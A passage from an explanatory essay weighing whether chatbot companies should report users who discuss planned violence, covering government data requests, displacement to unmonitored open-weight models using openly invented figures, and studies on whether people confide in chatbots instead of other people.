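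Governments can also ask companies for users' conversations. OpenAI received 146 requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it requires valid legal process unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. When a company reads and keeps more conversations for safety reasons, a less scrupulous government can demand more of them.

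Confidentiality has limits in therapy too, as defenders of reporting can point out. But a patient usually hears about those limits at the first appointment, from a person who will be in the room if anything goes wrong, while a chatbot's limits are set out in terms of service that few users read.

Reporting may also drive dangerous people to models that nobody monitors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people who are planning violence confide in a chatbot. When they learn that the company has begun reporting such users to the police, 40 of them move to an open-weight model on their own computers. If the company identifies 30% of the 60 who stay, the police hear about 18 people who would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The 40 who left, who are likely to be the more careful planners, now have a chatbot that never refuses, never suggests a helpline and leaves the company no record.

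Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many people would leave the monitored chatbot and how much it had been restraining them. Nobody has published data on either. The Tumbler Ridge shooter returned to the same company's product after the company banned her, which suggests that some people value a familiar chatbot more than secrecy. Publicity about arrests may make that less common. Some people might also stop talking to chatbots about violence altogether, which could be a benefit if, as critics of closed-loop conversations think, such talk strengthens the intention.

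### Whether people tell chatbots instead of each other

Areias and colleagues cite a finding that 35.2% of people used generative AI at least weekly for emotional support or mental health problems. The finding does not show whether they also talked to another person.

Common Sense Media, an American group that advises parents, asked 1,060 teenagers about this more directly in its survey *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). About a third of those who used AI companions had chosen to discuss something important or serious with one instead of with a person. This is perhaps the clearest sign that people sometimes confide in chatbots instead of each other. But a teenager who took one problem to a chatbot may have taken many others to friends, and might have told nobody about that one without the chatbot. Most of the users still spent more time with friends than with AI companions.

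Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the study can't show how much they would have socialised without one.

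No published study seems to have measured whether people with violent thoughts tell fewer friends once they have a chatbot to tell. Investigators could start with records they already have, using the Secret Service's method of counting who knew about an attack beforehand to study recent attacks. If attackers were telling chatbots instead of people, the friends and classmates of those who used a chatbot should have known less often than those of attackers who did not. The comparison would be rough, since secretive people may be more drawn to chatbots.

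Threat-assessment professionals told Mother Jones about several people whose planning a chatbot had accelerated, and said that other people had intervened before anyone got hurt. So other people sometimes find out about a plan even when the planner uses a chatbot. But these professionals hear about a case only after somebody has noticed and reported it, so they would never meet someone who had told only the chatbot.
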